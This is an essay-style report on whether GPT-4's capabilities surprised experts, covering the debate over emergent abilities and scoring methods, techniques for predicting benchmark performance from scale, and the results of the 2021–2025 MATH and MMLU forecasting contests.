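In their essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra and Piper treat this experience as typical of experts. Their systematic evidence comes from forecasting contests on MMLU and MATH, and from a survey in which researchers expected AI to need years for some tasks that ChatGPT or GPT-4 managed within months. They also cite statements by well-known scientists.

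The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had expected anything like a human mind to be hundreds of years away. He said the accelerating progress had "completely caught me off guard" and compared his feelings to terror at an oncoming tsunami. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, told a Senate committee that he and many others had been surprised by the "giant leap" of systems like ChatGPT.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio for work on neural networks, told the New York Times in May 2023 that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, but no longer did.

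These striking changes of mind weren't specifically about GPT-4. Hofstadter was describing a run of advances that included machine translation and poetry, Bengio named ChatGPT, and Hinton was talking about how soon AI would overtake people. A scientist might revise a forecast like Hinton's because of a single model, or because of ten years of steady progress he had previously discounted.

Cotra says that in her work as a grantmaker she talked to many researchers who were surprised by GPT-4's programming and reasoning in particular, even after they had used the free version of ChatGPT. Since they had already used a chatbot, their surprise was at GPT-4 itself rather than at chatbots in general. The conversations were private, so readers can't tell how many researchers she asked or what share of them had expected something like GPT-4.

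### Marcus's predictions

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, made seven predictions about GPT-4 in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4* (Marcus, 2022), published on Christmas Day, less than three months before the release. The version in Communications of the ACM contrasts them with the "tremendous optimism" about GPT-4 that he had heard from much of the AI community. This remark, made before the release by someone who didn't share the optimism, suggests that many insiders were expecting a great deal.

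Marcus called the coming GPT-4 a monster and didn't expect it to flop, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is just a taste of a "monster" GPT-4 says Gary Marcus*. His first prediction was that it would still be "a bull in a china shop" and make many stupid errors that were hard to predict. He had heard that its design was essentially the same as GPT-3's, so he concluded that it would still lack internal models of how the world works.

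GPT-4 did make stupid errors, as predicted. Lee reports that it repeatedly failed to square a term in a standard statistics problem and sometimes blamed the user when someone pointed out the mistake. Gates found that it couldn't solve Sudoku puzzles and that it attributed a wrong solution to a typing mistake.

In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus (2025) judged that his seven predictions had largely held true for every model released in 2024, with the last still pending. He wrote that he had been "right on the money", and he was confident enough to republish his essay of predictions before GPT-5, changing little besides the model's name.

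He deserves credit for making his predictions in public, but the one about errors was very likely to come true. He gave no error rate, so it would have held whether GPT-4 made half as many mistakes as GPT-3.5 or a tenth as many. His claim about internal models was riskier. The unicorn drawing is evidence against it, because GPT-4 had to represent the position of the head in some form to put the horn back. Its failures at planning are evidence that any such representation was patchy.

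Marcus had already had this argument with the blogger Scott Alexander in 2022. Alexander pointed out that OpenAI had soon fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's published lists of GPT errors, and he expected the same to happen with the company's image generator. Marcus accepted that the chance of a correct answer to any given question had risen, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. GPT-4 was consistent with both views, since it got many of the old questions right but could still make absurd mistakes on new ones. Alexander's expectation that new models would fix old flaws was more useful for forecasting, because it correctly predicted what the next model could do.

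People who had expected larger models to keep gaining abilities have the best claim not to have been surprised by GPT-4. Gwern Branwen had argued this at length since 2020, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. His general thesis about scale fits GPT-4 well, but it doesn't predict a score of 86.4% on MMLU or which exams a model will fail.

### Memory and selection

Almost all accounts of surprise at GPT-4 date from after the event, and some have changed. In 2023 Gates wrote that OpenAI had met his challenge in "just a few months". By 2025 he remembered it as about six months, though the dates he gave earlier put it at less than three. Bubeck has described two experiences that could both have happened but can't both be the moment he was convinced. In March 2023 he said that mathematical puzzles had left him wondering whether GPT-4 was merely matching patterns, and that its drawing of a unicorn changed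 his mind. Two years later he said that seeing it solve his supposedly impossible problem had changed his life.

People's actions before GPT-4 are better evidence of what they expected than their later recollections. Few mathematicians would spend a year trying to prove that something is impossible if they expected to see it soon, so Bubeck's surprise is the most credible of all, even if he has since made the story neater in retelling it.

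Several of these people were also comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3. Gates, Khan and Bubeck all say that GPT-3 had not impressed them as a sign of real intelligence or as a practical tool. Anyone who hadn't followed the models in between saw more than two years of progress at once in GPT-4.

Journalists will readily report that a famous sceptic has changed his mind, but a researcher who expected roughly what happened has nothing to announce and may not want to seem boastful. We therefore can't infer from these accounts what proportion of experts GPT-4 surprised. They do establish that some very well-informed people did not expect GPT-4 to be as capable as it was, including a few who had staked time or reputation on the opposite view.

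## Predicting a model's abilities from its size

In 2022, the year before GPT-4 came out, two groups of researchers argued that many of a large language model's abilities can't be predicted from smaller models. If they were right, some surprise at each new model is unavoidable, and the people GPT-4 astonished couldn't have predicted its abilities much better. The other possibility is that the smaller models had been improving all along and researchers had measured them too crudely to notice.

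### The case for unpredictable jumps

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) pointed out that loss falls smoothly as models get larger, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. One of their examples is three-digit addition by GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained in several sizes.

| Size of GPT-3 model (parameters) | Correct three-digit sums |
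|---|---|
| Under 6 billion | Under 1% |
| 13 billion | 8% |
| 175 billion | 80% |

Anyone who had extended the line from the models under 6 billion parameters would have predicted that the full GPT-3 couldn't add.

Ganguli and colleagues write that a model's average error is easier to predict than a specific ability, just as a season's average weather is much easier to predict than a given day's. Three-digit sums, for example, make up too little of the text to change a model's average error much. The researchers also cite Gopher, a model from Google's DeepMind laboratory. On MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, every version of Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%.

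A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As models get larger, their scores stay near the level of guessing up to some size, and then rise well above that level.

The size at which this happens varies from one family of models to another. On a set of arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition, GPT-3 started to succeed at 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion and about five times as much training compute. A forecaster who used GPT-3's threshold to predict LaMDA's would therefore have guessed far too low.

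Developers have misjudged the limits of their own models. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers thought the network's design might be the cause and suggested trying a different design at a similar size. Google later trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, with roughly eight times GPT-3's compute, and it did better than chance on the task without that design change.

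Wei and colleagues concluded that forecasters can't predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. That holds for extrapolating test scores, because a flat score doesn't show at what size it will start to rise. It doesn't necessarily hold for other measurements of the same models. On six tasks where small models' scores were flat, Wei and colleagues found that the models' loss on the correct answers was already improving. They didn't think this solved the problem, because the loss didn't indicate the size at which the score would rise sharply.

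### The scoring rule

In the best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford argued that most of the jumps come from how researchers mark the answers.

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits. Under the usual marking scheme, the answer counts only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the answer is L tokens long, then

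accuracy ≈ p^L

If the answer has ten tokens, a small model that gets 50% of tokens right produces a fully correct answer 0.1% of the time. A larger model that gets 80% right succeeds 11% of the time, and a still larger one at 95% succeeds 60% of the time. The share of fully correct answers therefore understates the first improvement, when a 30-point rise in token accuracy adds only 11 points, and overstates the second, when a 15-point rise adds 49.

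A small test makes this worse. On a test of 100 questions, the first model would score zero about nine times in ten, and researchers would then conclude that it lacked the ability.

The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit isn't true. They therefore checked whether real models behave as it predicts by giving GPT-3 models of different sizes two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. Under the usual marking, the ability appeared suddenly as model size increased, but when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, the improvement was smooth. They also generated many more questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

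They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks put together by hundreds of researchers. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under one of two marking schemes. One gives credit only if the answer exactly matches the correct text, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. BIG-Bench often marks the same task in several ways, so the percentage doesn't simply reflect how common these two schemes are. When the researchers re-marked some of LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which gives partial credit for putting some probability on the right option, the jumps disappeared.

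This is a convincing explanation of the arithmetic results, and it suggests how to forecast them. Developers could measure the token rate on small models, extend that curve, and raise the result to the power L. But the formula magnifies errors in the predicted token rate. If a forecaster expects a token rate of 93% and the model reaches 95%, the predicted score on a ten-token answer is 48% and the actual score is 60%.

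### What the reply leaves unexplained

Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* illustrates the case for partial credit with the sum 100 + 278. An answer of 376 is much closer than −9.34, and scoring both as zero loses that information. But neither answer helps someone who needs the total. Jason Wei made this objection, arguing that only the right answer matters in arithmetic.

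Both sides are right because they are answering different questions. Schaeffer and his colleagues showed that the inner workings of a model need not change suddenly, while Wei argued that its usefulness does. An objection from Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University whom Quanta Magazine also interviewed, matters more for forecasting. Li noted that the paper doesn't explain how to tell in advance which scores will jump, or when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable.

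Some researchers also think that real jumps remain even with better scoring. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic told the magazine that discontinuities appear even in one-step tasks and with continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point. This is evidence that sudden reorganisation can occur inside a language model, but a sudden change in a small model's vocabulary does not show that a large model can suddenly learn to program.

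*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports a finding by Du and colleagues (2024) that is more useful to forecasters. They found that an ability appears when a model's loss falls below a certain threshold, however researchers score the answers. Since developers can predict loss, they could work out when a planned model will cross the threshold, provided they know where it is. But the only obvious way to find the threshold is to train a model that passes it, so the finding would help a company catching up with its rivals much more than the company in the lead.

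*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, still presents these abilities as hard to predict from smaller models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that whether they appear suddenly is contested.

### The wrong options in multiple-choice tests

MMLU was one of the original examples of a jump, even though multiple-choice tests should be easy to predict because the model only picks a single letter. In 2024, Schaeffer and Koyejo returned to the problem with a larger team and found a cause their first paper had missed.

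Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, give the example of a model that assigns 40% probability to the correct option out of four. The model answers correctly if it splits the other 60% evenly, giving each wrong option 20%, but incorrectly if it puts the whole 60% on one wrong option. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases because it depends only on the 40%.

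A model can therefore improve at predicting text and get worse at the test. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and a tempting wrong one 1%, with the rest on words that aren't among the options. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The correct answer is now twice as probable, but the larger model fails the question because it gives the wrong answer a higher probability. These numbers are invented, but the researchers found that the probabilities of right and wrong options do tend to rise together as models grow. This is probably because larger models get better at recognising plausible answers, and test writers try to make the wrong options plausible.

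Researchers tested how the scoring method affects the link between training compute and performance, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the models' results correlated with training compute. On a benchmark of school science questions, the probability that models gave to the correct answer correlated with compute at above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when the researchers considered only the listed answer choices, and fell again when they marked each answer right or wrong.

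Switching to the Brier score hardly helped. This limits the lesson of the first paper, in which the Brier score had made LaMDA's jumps disappear. A curve can look smooth and still be hard to predict, since the Brier score also depends on the probability the model gives each wrong option. The fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole test either, because a shift of probability from one wrong option to another matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the right answer.

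The researchers suggest separately forecasting the probability a model gives each answer option on each question. They don't know whether this would work, because the probabilities of the wrong options can vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right one. Most of their models were also small, with at most 13 billion parameters. But the mechanism doesn't depend on size, and it explains why a company might forecast a model's loss almost perfectly and still be unsure of its MMLU score.

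### Measuring very low success rates

On tasks where the model writes its own answer, the main obstacle to prediction is that small models seem to score zero. OpenAI ran into this when it predicted GPT-4's coding ability, so it left out problems that its small models never solved. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, found a way to keep more of these problems.

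Their method, PassUntil, has the model attempt a problem repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of words, until it has succeeded once or twice. If the first success comes on attempt 20,000, the estimated success rate is 1 in 20,000, or 0.005%. The researchers gave up on a problem after about 100,000 attempts. An ordinary test with one attempt per problem would give a model with a 0.005% success rate the same score as one that never succeeds.

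With these tiny success rates, they could fit nearly the same law that OpenAI used for its coding forecast, with parameter count in place of compute. They trained their own models, fitted the law to those with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, and used it to predict the results of a model with 2.4 billion.

| Task | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first set of models | 5.987% | 5.990% |
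| HumanEval, second set of models | 4.402% | 4.279% |
| Questions about dates | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Guessing films from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The paper's abstract highlights the result in the first line, where the error is one part in 2,000. That precision must be partly luck, because the same method missed by 3% on the same benchmark with the other set of models, and by 19% on the emoji task. The emoji result is still impressive, since that task was a standard example of an emergent ability. The largest model got it right about once in 400 attempts, so on an ordinary test it would have appeared to fail almost completely.

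The extrapolation was also short. The final model had about 2.6 times the compute of the largest one in the fit, whereas OpenAI's coding forecast covered a thousandfold gap. Hu and colleagues published their method and figures in much more detail than OpenAI did, but they attempted a far easier prediction. They hadn't tried the method on models of 10 billion parameters or more, and it doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives a 25% success rate that hides small improvements.

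### Tasks that outrun the law

Hu and colleagues also found tasks that their law couldn't fit. They tried eight puzzles in which the model must pick up an unusual pattern, such as a strange date format, from a few examples. On five of them, success grew faster than the law allows, and on the other three the smallest models failed so completely that the researchers couldn't tell whether it did.

The mirage argument explains how a smooth law can produce a sharp rise in the score, but not why the improvement here was faster than the law itself allows. The number of steps in a task can't be the reason either. Hu and colleagues proved that if every step follows the law, success on the whole task grows more slowly than the law predicts, because the hardest step limits it.

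They suggest instead that a model may have more than one way of solving a problem. For instance, imagine a small model solves a puzzle 0.1% of the time by copying similar examples and 0.001% of the time by working out the rule. Each increase in size doubles the first rate and multiplies the second by 50. The next model's rates are 0.2% and 0.05%, so copying still accounts for most of the successes, but the rates for the model after that are 0.4% and 2.5%. The total success rate goes from about 0.1% to 0.25% and then to 2.9%. A forecaster who extrapolated from very accurate measurements of the first two totals would have predicted about 0.6% for the third model, roughly a fifth of the true figure.

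If some abilities develop this way, measuring the total success rate more precisely won't be enough to predict them. Forecasters would need to look inside the small model and find the second method while it is still too weak to affect the results. The evidence is thin, since the researchers showed only that a curve that assumes two methods fits their data better, and a more flexible curve usually does. Even so, this is the best reason in the literature to think that some jumps would surprise a careful forecaster. Those jumps would still be predictable in principle, because the small model already contains the second method.

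### Forecasts across many models

Most forecasters can't train a series of models, so they have to work from published results. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) related BIG-Bench scores to training compute. According to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), Owen found that performance was predictable across many tasks combined but not on individual tasks. This fits Ganguli's comparison with the weather.

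Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods of predicting benchmark scores, using 38 models and six benchmarks. Each method starts from either the compute used to train a model or its release date. Some methods predict the score directly from this input, using an S-shaped curve that levels off at 0% and 100%. The others first predict a general measure of ability and then convert it into a score. One measure is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The other is PC-1, a single number, calculated from a model's results on many benchmarks, that captures most of the differences between models.

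To test the methods, the researchers sorted the models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They measured errors only on the best models of each period. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
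|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods use the date and ignore size. The researchers suspect that the date works well because it reflects better training techniques as well as more compute. But a method based on dates predicts what the best model of a given month will score, so it doesn't help a company predict how its own next model will do. There were also few leading models to test on, and some of the test periods were only two months long, so the errors over a year could be much larger.

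The researchers then used the Elo method to make real forecasts, because Elo ratings were available for nearly all the leading models. They predicted that the best systems would reach 87% (85% in another passage of the paper) by the start of 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real software bugs. The best score by then was 80.9%. The six-point miss was smaller than the method's typical error in the backtest, so this was a good forecast. It was too high, although the researchers had worried that it would be too low because it made no allowance for models that spend extra computation on reasoning before they answer.

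The program used to run a model can change its score by more than the forecasting error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' own simple program and 62.2% with the best public one. The researchers therefore made a separate forecast of 54% for models run with the simple program. Anyone who compared that forecast with companies' published scores would wrongly conclude that it was far too low.

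They were also much less certain about some benchmarks than others. They expected the best systems to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For matching human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the interval was August 2025 to May 2033.

### What developers can predict before training

Later work has added details that the simple laws leave out. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) accounts for how much text the model gets with each question, including solved examples. A model that sees no examples may fail a task it could do with twenty, but a law based on compute alone predicts the same result in both cases.

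They fitted their formula to twelve versions of two of Meta's Llama 2 models, then tested it on five other models in arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and translation. Thirteen of the fifteen predictions were off by less than 7 points on a scale of 100. The other two, both in common-sense reasoning, were off by 10 and 26 points. The test model with the most training compute, Google's Gemma-2-27B, had about thirteen times as much as any model used to fit the formula. All five test models already existed, so this was a test on unseen data and not a forecast. It was a hard test because most of the models came from companies other than Meta.

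GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than GPT-3.5 on MMLU, an improvement that a forecaster could have foreseen with an error of 5 or 6 points but not with an error of 26. Before training a model, a developer can now expect to predict its loss closely and its average score over many tasks roughly. The developer can also predict success at a particular task, such as programming, if a computer can check the answers and smaller models succeed at least occasionally. With PassUntil, about one success in 100,000 attempts is enough, though this has been shown only for small models.

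Forecasts of a model's score on a single multiple-choice test are less reliable. If all the smaller models fail a task completely, the developer has no trend to extrapolate.

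## The MATH and MMLU forecasting contests, 2021 to 2025

Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, who had helped create MATH and MMLU, started a contest in August 2021, nineteen months before GPT-4's release. Its results show how well people outside the AI companies could forecast benchmark scores. *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (Bounded Regret, 2021) describes the contest.

His research group commissioned six questions on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Two were about which countries and organisations would use the most computing power. For each of the other four, forecasters predicted the best published score on one benchmark as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Besides MATH and MMLU, the benchmarks were Something Something v2, which tests whether a program can recognise what happens in short videos, and a version of the image collection CIFAR-10 that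 measures robustness, meaning how well a program recognises images deliberately altered to fool it.

Forecasters gave a probability distribution for each date. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, or about $20 per participant per date.

A score could count even if the model was secret, as long as a paper or a laboratory's official announcement reported the score. For MMLU, developers must not have trained the model specifically on the benchmark's own data. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, later adopted the same rules for its own question, *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* ("SOTA" means state of the art, the best result so far).

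### The first results

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (altered images) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best MATH score when the contest opened was 6.9%, so the forecasters expected a gain of about 6 percentage points and the actual gain was 43. On MMLU they expected a gain of 7 points, from 49.8%, and the actual gain was 18. Progress on MATH "ended up being much faster than predicted", as Steinhardt (2022) wrote in the abstract of a talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*

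Both results were above the forecasters' 90% credible intervals, so each had a surprisal of at least 4.3 bits. A calibrated forecaster answering four independent questions would get two or more results outside their 90% intervals only about 5% of the time.

The video and robustness results were inside the intervals. The robustness result was 4 points below the forecast, which Steinhardt found somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI was becoming more capable quickly and safer only slowly. A miss that small on one benchmark is weak evidence for that.

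The crowd of forecasters expected faster progress than two people who knew the subject better, and was closer to the actual results. The crowd predicted 52% on MATH for 2025, and Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that progress on that scale "still just seems wild to me". Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster with a strong interest in AI, also entered the contest and predicted slower progress than the crowd on both MATH and MMLU.

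### The deadline, the interface and the pay

The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google language model specialised in mathematics and science. Google published it on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts resolved, and Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence. The best previous score was about 7%, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast would have been 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low.

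An earlier deadline would only have delayed the miss on MATH. Minerva's score would have counted towards the question for June 2023, for which the 2021 forecast was 21%. The timing also doesn't explain the miss on MMLU, where the best score came from a different model, DeepMind's Chinchilla.

Another excuse is that Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Lifland had complained about this before the results were known. Afterwards he gave a 40% chance that, without the limit, the MMLU result would have been inside his 90% interval. On MATH he hadn't reached the limit, and he thought he would very likely have missed anyway.

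The forecasters may also have lacked skill or motivation, given that they stood to earn little. Steinhardt later said they hadn't seemed especially good at AI questions, or perhaps hadn't been trying hard enough.

He could check this because he had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast of the best MATH score in 2026 from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. The forecasters used software that let them draw any distribution they liked. Minerva's 50.3%, which Google achieved in 2022, was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, meaning Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance of a higher score by 2026. Samotsvety gave no figure for 2022, but it must have considered such a score very unlikely by then.

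Steinhardt concluded in 2022 that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the Hypermind crowd. His evidence was thin because, as he admitted, no researchers had registered forecasts. He relied on his own surprise, his impression that he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues, and remarks such as one person's comment that MATH was a pointless dataset because it was so far beyond what models could do. A year later he partly changed his mind, after AI specialists in a separate tournament seemed to forecast both benchmarks better than generalists did.

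### What the forecasters missed about MATH

In the summer of 2021, hardly anyone had tried to do well on MATH. The published results came from a version of GPT-2 trained on mathematics and from GPT-3 with a few examples in its input. Nobody knew what a serious attempt would achieve, so a score of 6.9% was weak evidence of how hard the problems were for language models.

After Minerva, a commenter on Steinhardt's results, who acknowledged having the benefit of hindsight, suggested looking at progress on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. A forecaster who had collected a few such cases would probably have given a much wider distribution for MATH.

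The MATH paper had also given forecasters reason to expect slow progress. It reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and said that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models. It was right about the need for better algorithms, but they arrived within about a year.

Minerva combined several techniques. Its developers trained it further on scientific papers and on web pages containing mathematics, and had it write out its reasoning step by step. The model also wrote many solutions to each problem and submitted the most common final answer. This method, called majority voting, works because correct solutions lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. If a model finds the right answer in 30% of its attempts and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, voting over many attempts will nearly always pick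 the right one.

Model size mattered less than training data and methods. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022), Steinhardt noted that the largest Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, scored only 7 points higher than the version with 62 billion. The smaller version must therefore have scored about 43%, with roughly a third of GPT-3's parameters. A forecaster who had predicted perfectly how large language models would become, but hadn't considered training data and methods, would still have missed most of the jump.

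Some forecasters also seem to have accepted that MATH was difficult without checking the problems themselves. One person who had bet against rapid progress relied on other people's descriptions and hand-picked examples until Minerva's result, then downloaded the problems and decided that they were relatively easy.

### Steinhardt's forecasts for June 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt challenged researchers, starting with himself, to register forecasts for the following year. He and his research group spent an hour on the exercise.

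For MATH, he started with the trend. The best score had risen by about 2.9 points a month since the benchmark appeared, which would take it to 85% by June 2023. But scores on older benchmarks had usually risen quickly at first and then more slowly. He guessed that progress would be 60% as fast as before, which gave an estimate of 71%.

He then listed ways to improve on Minerva and estimated how many points each would add. He found a total gain of 14 points easy to imagine, 21 fairly plausible, and 28 not out of the question, which gave a range of about 64% to 78%. He was encouraged that the 62-billion-parameter model, given 256 attempts at each problem, found a correct solution at least once for at least 68% of the problems. The model could therefore already produce the right answer to many of the problems it got wrong, but had failed to choose it.

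Steinhardt also considered the chance that nobody would try to improve on the MATH results. He counted six papers since the start of 2019 introducing a new leading language model, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers appear at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is e^(−1.7), or 18%. For papers specifically about mathematics, he guessed a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 6%. He put the chance of no significant progress higher, at 12%, because the two are probably correlated and the makers of a new model might not test it on MATH.

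Chinchilla had the best MMLU score, 67.5%, but on the 19 scientific and mathematical subjects out of 57, Minerva scored 75% and Chinchilla 54.9%. A model that matched the better of the two on every subject would gain (75 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points and reach 74.2%. Steinhardt gave a 65% chance that someone would train a model combining their strengths. The trend, slowed by a quarter, would add another 10.8 points and bring the score to 85%. His median forecast was 83%.

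The Hypermind crowd's forecast was 72.5%, lower than Google could probably have reached by combining two existing models. Steinhardt pointed this out publicly, and the crowd had about another month to revise its forecast.

### The 2023 results

The best MATH score as of 30 June 2023 was 69.6%, from an OpenAI experiment with a version of GPT-4. The best MMLU score was GPT-4's 86.4%. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, calculated that these scores were at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts.

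GPT-4's MMLU score carried about 1.6 bits of surprise for Steinhardt, only slightly more than a coin toss. He made the forecast eight months before GPT-4's release, and his published reasoning used public information. This is some of the best evidence against the claim that GPT-4's abilities surprised everyone, at least on exam questions.

The Metaculus crowd did about as well as Steinhardt, who judged that it had done slightly better because it was a little more optimistic about MMLU. The two records are not independent, because he had looked at the crowd's median of 74% for MATH before finishing his own forecast and had moved his numbers towards it.

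Hypermind's forecasts were too low again. Its median for MATH was 64.1% and the result was inside its range, so it arguably beat Steinhardt there, because he had spread his probability more widely. On MMLU the result was far outside Hypermind's range for the second year in a row. A contestant suggested that Hypermind's traders knew less about AI, and that the site anchored them by showing the current score next to the question. The same contestant had declined to forecast MMLU after learning GPT-4's score many months before it was public. Another commenter replied that prediction markets should welcome inside information, since it makes them more accurate.

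Steinhardt warned that two questions are a small sample. The sample is effectively even smaller, because GPT-4 determined both results. If OpenAI had postponed the release until July and withheld the scores, both results might well have been lower, and the same forecasts would have looked too optimistic.

The contest rules also affected how accurate the forecasts looked. The OpenAI experiment included a method of choosing among many solutions that beat majority voting by about 10 points, but it didn't count because it had been trained on data the rules prohibited. Counting it would have raised the MATH result to nearly 80%, well above Steinhardt's median forecast instead of slightly below it. Steinhardt also judged the MATH question himself, an arrangement he admitted was "a bit sketchy". His ruling didn't obviously favour him, since either score would have been within his expectations.

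The Metaculus crowd grew more optimistic about MATH over the year, which made its forecast worse. According to Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, its final median was 76.3%, with half of the probability between 70.7% and 79.5%. The actual result, 69.6%, was just below that range. The crowd's forecast was too high, but its error was much smaller than that of the 2021 forecasters, who had guessed too low.

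### Which of his reasons proved right

Steinhardt compared his list of possible improvements on MATH with what seemed to have happened, because a forecaster can get the right number for the wrong reasons. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Source of improvement | Expected in July 2022 | Estimated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Better method than majority voting | 8, perhaps 25 | About 10, but against the rules |
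| Further training on mathematical text | 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, perhaps 10 | 8 |
| Better balance between model size and data | 4, but unlikely to happen | 4 |
| Larger model | About 2, if it happened | 5 |
| More general training data | Not considered | 2 |

In the last column, the gains that counted add up to 18 points, close to the actual rise of 19. He had expected only some of the sources he listed to contribute, but most of them did.

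His two clear mistakes were forgetting that developers usually train larger models on more data and assuming that every change would be an improvement. In the OpenAI experiment, researchers trained GPT-4 further on only 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, compared with 26 billion for Minerva.

Crediting Steinhardt with the 8 points for step-by-step reasoning is also generous, because he had mostly been thinking of better prompts. OpenAI instead had the model write solutions to practice problems, then trained it on the ones that reached the right answer. OpenAI did this only to make the model lay out its steps in a consistent format. Steinhardt inferred that it had also raised accuracy, because a similar technique had raised another model's score on GSM-8K, the school mathematics test, from 74% to 82%.

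Much of the last column is guesswork, because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training data. Steinhardt could have divided the 18 points quite differently, and nobody could have proved him wrong. The comparison does show that he had anticipated most of the plausible causes, which the 2021 forecasters cannot have done.

His reasoning about MMLU was simpler and held up better. He had predicted that gains would come from general improvements in language models rather than work aimed at the test, and GPT-4 got its score with only five solved examples in its input. He had slightly underestimated what scale alone would do, since GPT-4 didn't use the better step-by-step prompts he had expected to help, or look up facts in a database, which he had given a 20% chance.

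### The 2024 and 2025 questions

The contest's last two dates produced no drama, because the 2021 forecasts for MATH had already failed by the summer of 2023.

| Best MATH score on 30 June | Hypermind, August 2021 | Metaculus, July 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | – | 50.3% |
| 2023 | 21% | 74% | 69.6% |
| 2024 | 31% | 83% | At least 69.6% |
| 2025 | 52% | 88% | At least 94.8% |

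The last two results are minimums because the best score to date can't fall. The 94.8% comes from a separate Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), which resolved on 1 January 2025. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had reached about 95% in September 2024. In 2025 a developer reported 97.3% on a 500-problem subset.

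The 2021 forecast of 52% for 2025 was at least 43 points too low. Its range ran from roughly 40% to 60%, and even if the interface had made that too narrow, the forecasters would hardly have wanted a range wide enough to include a result in the mid-nineties. The Metaculus crowd of July 2022, which had the great advantage of having seen Minerva, was only about 7 points too low for 2025.

The exact result for 2024 depends partly on whether models may use calculators. In August 2023, researchers reported a score of 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. Someone who had helped collect the human scores objected that the people taking the test hadn't been allowed calculators. In some school competitions, every answer is a whole number below 1,000, so a program can try them all. Others replied that they saw nothing in the wording of Steinhardt's Metaculus question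 that excluded such a model. With scores this high, the decision about which models are eligible could change the result more than another year of progress would.

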